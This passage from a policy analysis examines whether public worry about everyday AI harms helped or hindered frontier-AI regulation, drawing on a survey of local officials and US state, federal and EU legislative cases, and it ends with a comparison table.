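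The AI Act is the kind of law that supporters of carry-over look for. Its rules on everyday uses of AI gave legislators a text to amend, so they didn't have to build support for a separate law on frontier models. But a new technology and a wave of expert warnings prompted the amendment, and there is little sign that voters' worry about hiring software created any demand for rules on advanced models.

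Later events do not fit substitution well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the everyday protections, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring, while the duties on the most capable models stayed in force.

### How local officials see the risks

Politicians may also be worried themselves. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Their expectations for 2025 to 2050 resemble the public's concerns:

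| Expected effect of AI | Share of officials |
|---|---|
| More surveillance | 83% |
| More misinformation | 69% |
| Weaker data security | 64% |
| Worse mental health | 63% |
| More political polarization | 59% |
| Fewer jobs in their community | 48% |

Loss of control doesn't appear in the main findings, so the survey can't show whether officials would have ranked it low. The closest items concern international conflict, and about a quarter of officials answered "don't know" to them.

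Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% in a year, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The two parties expected similar effects from AI but differed more over what to do about them. The most popular policies were stricter data privacy rules (80%), retraining (76%) and rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair (72%). Only the last is close to a rule for frontier AI, and an official could support it while thinking only of faulty hiring software.

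Only 30% of the officials surveyed felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52% did not. Officials who feel uninformed are likely to depend on whoever explains the subject to them, whether a safety researcher or a lobbyist. These officials don't vote on frontier rules, and the survey is more than three years old, so it is weak evidence about Congress after Mythos. Still, it suggests that many politicians don't need public pressure to care about everyday harm but might need someone to explain catastrophic risk.

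### Which pressures made the difference

Public worry shows most clearly in the laws that politicians were afraid to override. The failed Senate compromise, the president's order and the FRONTIER Act all made exceptions for laws that protect children. The people who wanted to limit state AI laws evidently thought they would lose too much support by overriding these. None of the frontier laws shows public worry as clearly.

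Incidents and new AI abilities explain the timing of federal action better than public opinion does. In 2024, a large majority of Americans already supported testing AI before release, but the White House changed course only in 2026, after Mythos and the break-ins by AI agents. High public support may still have made the change easier.

The influence of expert warnings is hard to separate from that of incidents, because experts used the incidents as evidence. The clearest case of expert influence is California, where an expert report came before SB 53 and the law reflects the report's advice.

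**Industry lobbying** did more to weaken frontier rules than to prevent them. It contributed to the veto of SB 1047 and the changes to the RAISE Act. It was less successful against popular laws on everyday harms. The industry lost the 2025 Senate vote and the committee vote on the GUARD Act, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

**Party interest** also shaped events, but both parties were divided. Republicans proposed the ban on state laws, and all but one senator then voted to remove it. Sixteen days after Democrats won control of Congress, which improved her bargaining position, Trahan offered to let stronger state laws survive. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally wanted stricter regulation than Republicans, but that members within each party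 disagreed.

### The cases compared

The marks show whether worry about everyday harm pushed toward or away from measures against catastrophic risk, even if the push didn't succeed.

| Case | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Senate vote on state AI laws, July 2025 | Helped | Arguments about children and consumers kept states free to pass frontier rules |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Unclear | It spared child safety laws in its proposal to Congress, but frontier laws might have been a target anyway |
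| White House offer to Congress, June 2026 | Hindered | The White House used demand for child safety laws as leverage against state AI laws, though no deal passed |
| California, SB 53 and SB 243 | Unclear | The chatbot law didn't displace the frontier law, but experts did more than public worry to shape the latter |
| New York, RAISE Act | Unclear | It passed after a chatbot law, but its sponsors relied on catastrophic risk and industry lobbying weakened it |
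| Federal bills on children and chatbots | Unclear | They fit both claims until one becomes law and Congress either continues or stops |
| FRONTIER Act | Unclear | Child safety groups probably helped to narrow its preemption, but it hasn't passed |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Unclear | Incidents and expert warnings explain it better, and its commitments are voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Helped | A law on everyday harm gave legislators a ready means of regulating the most capable models |
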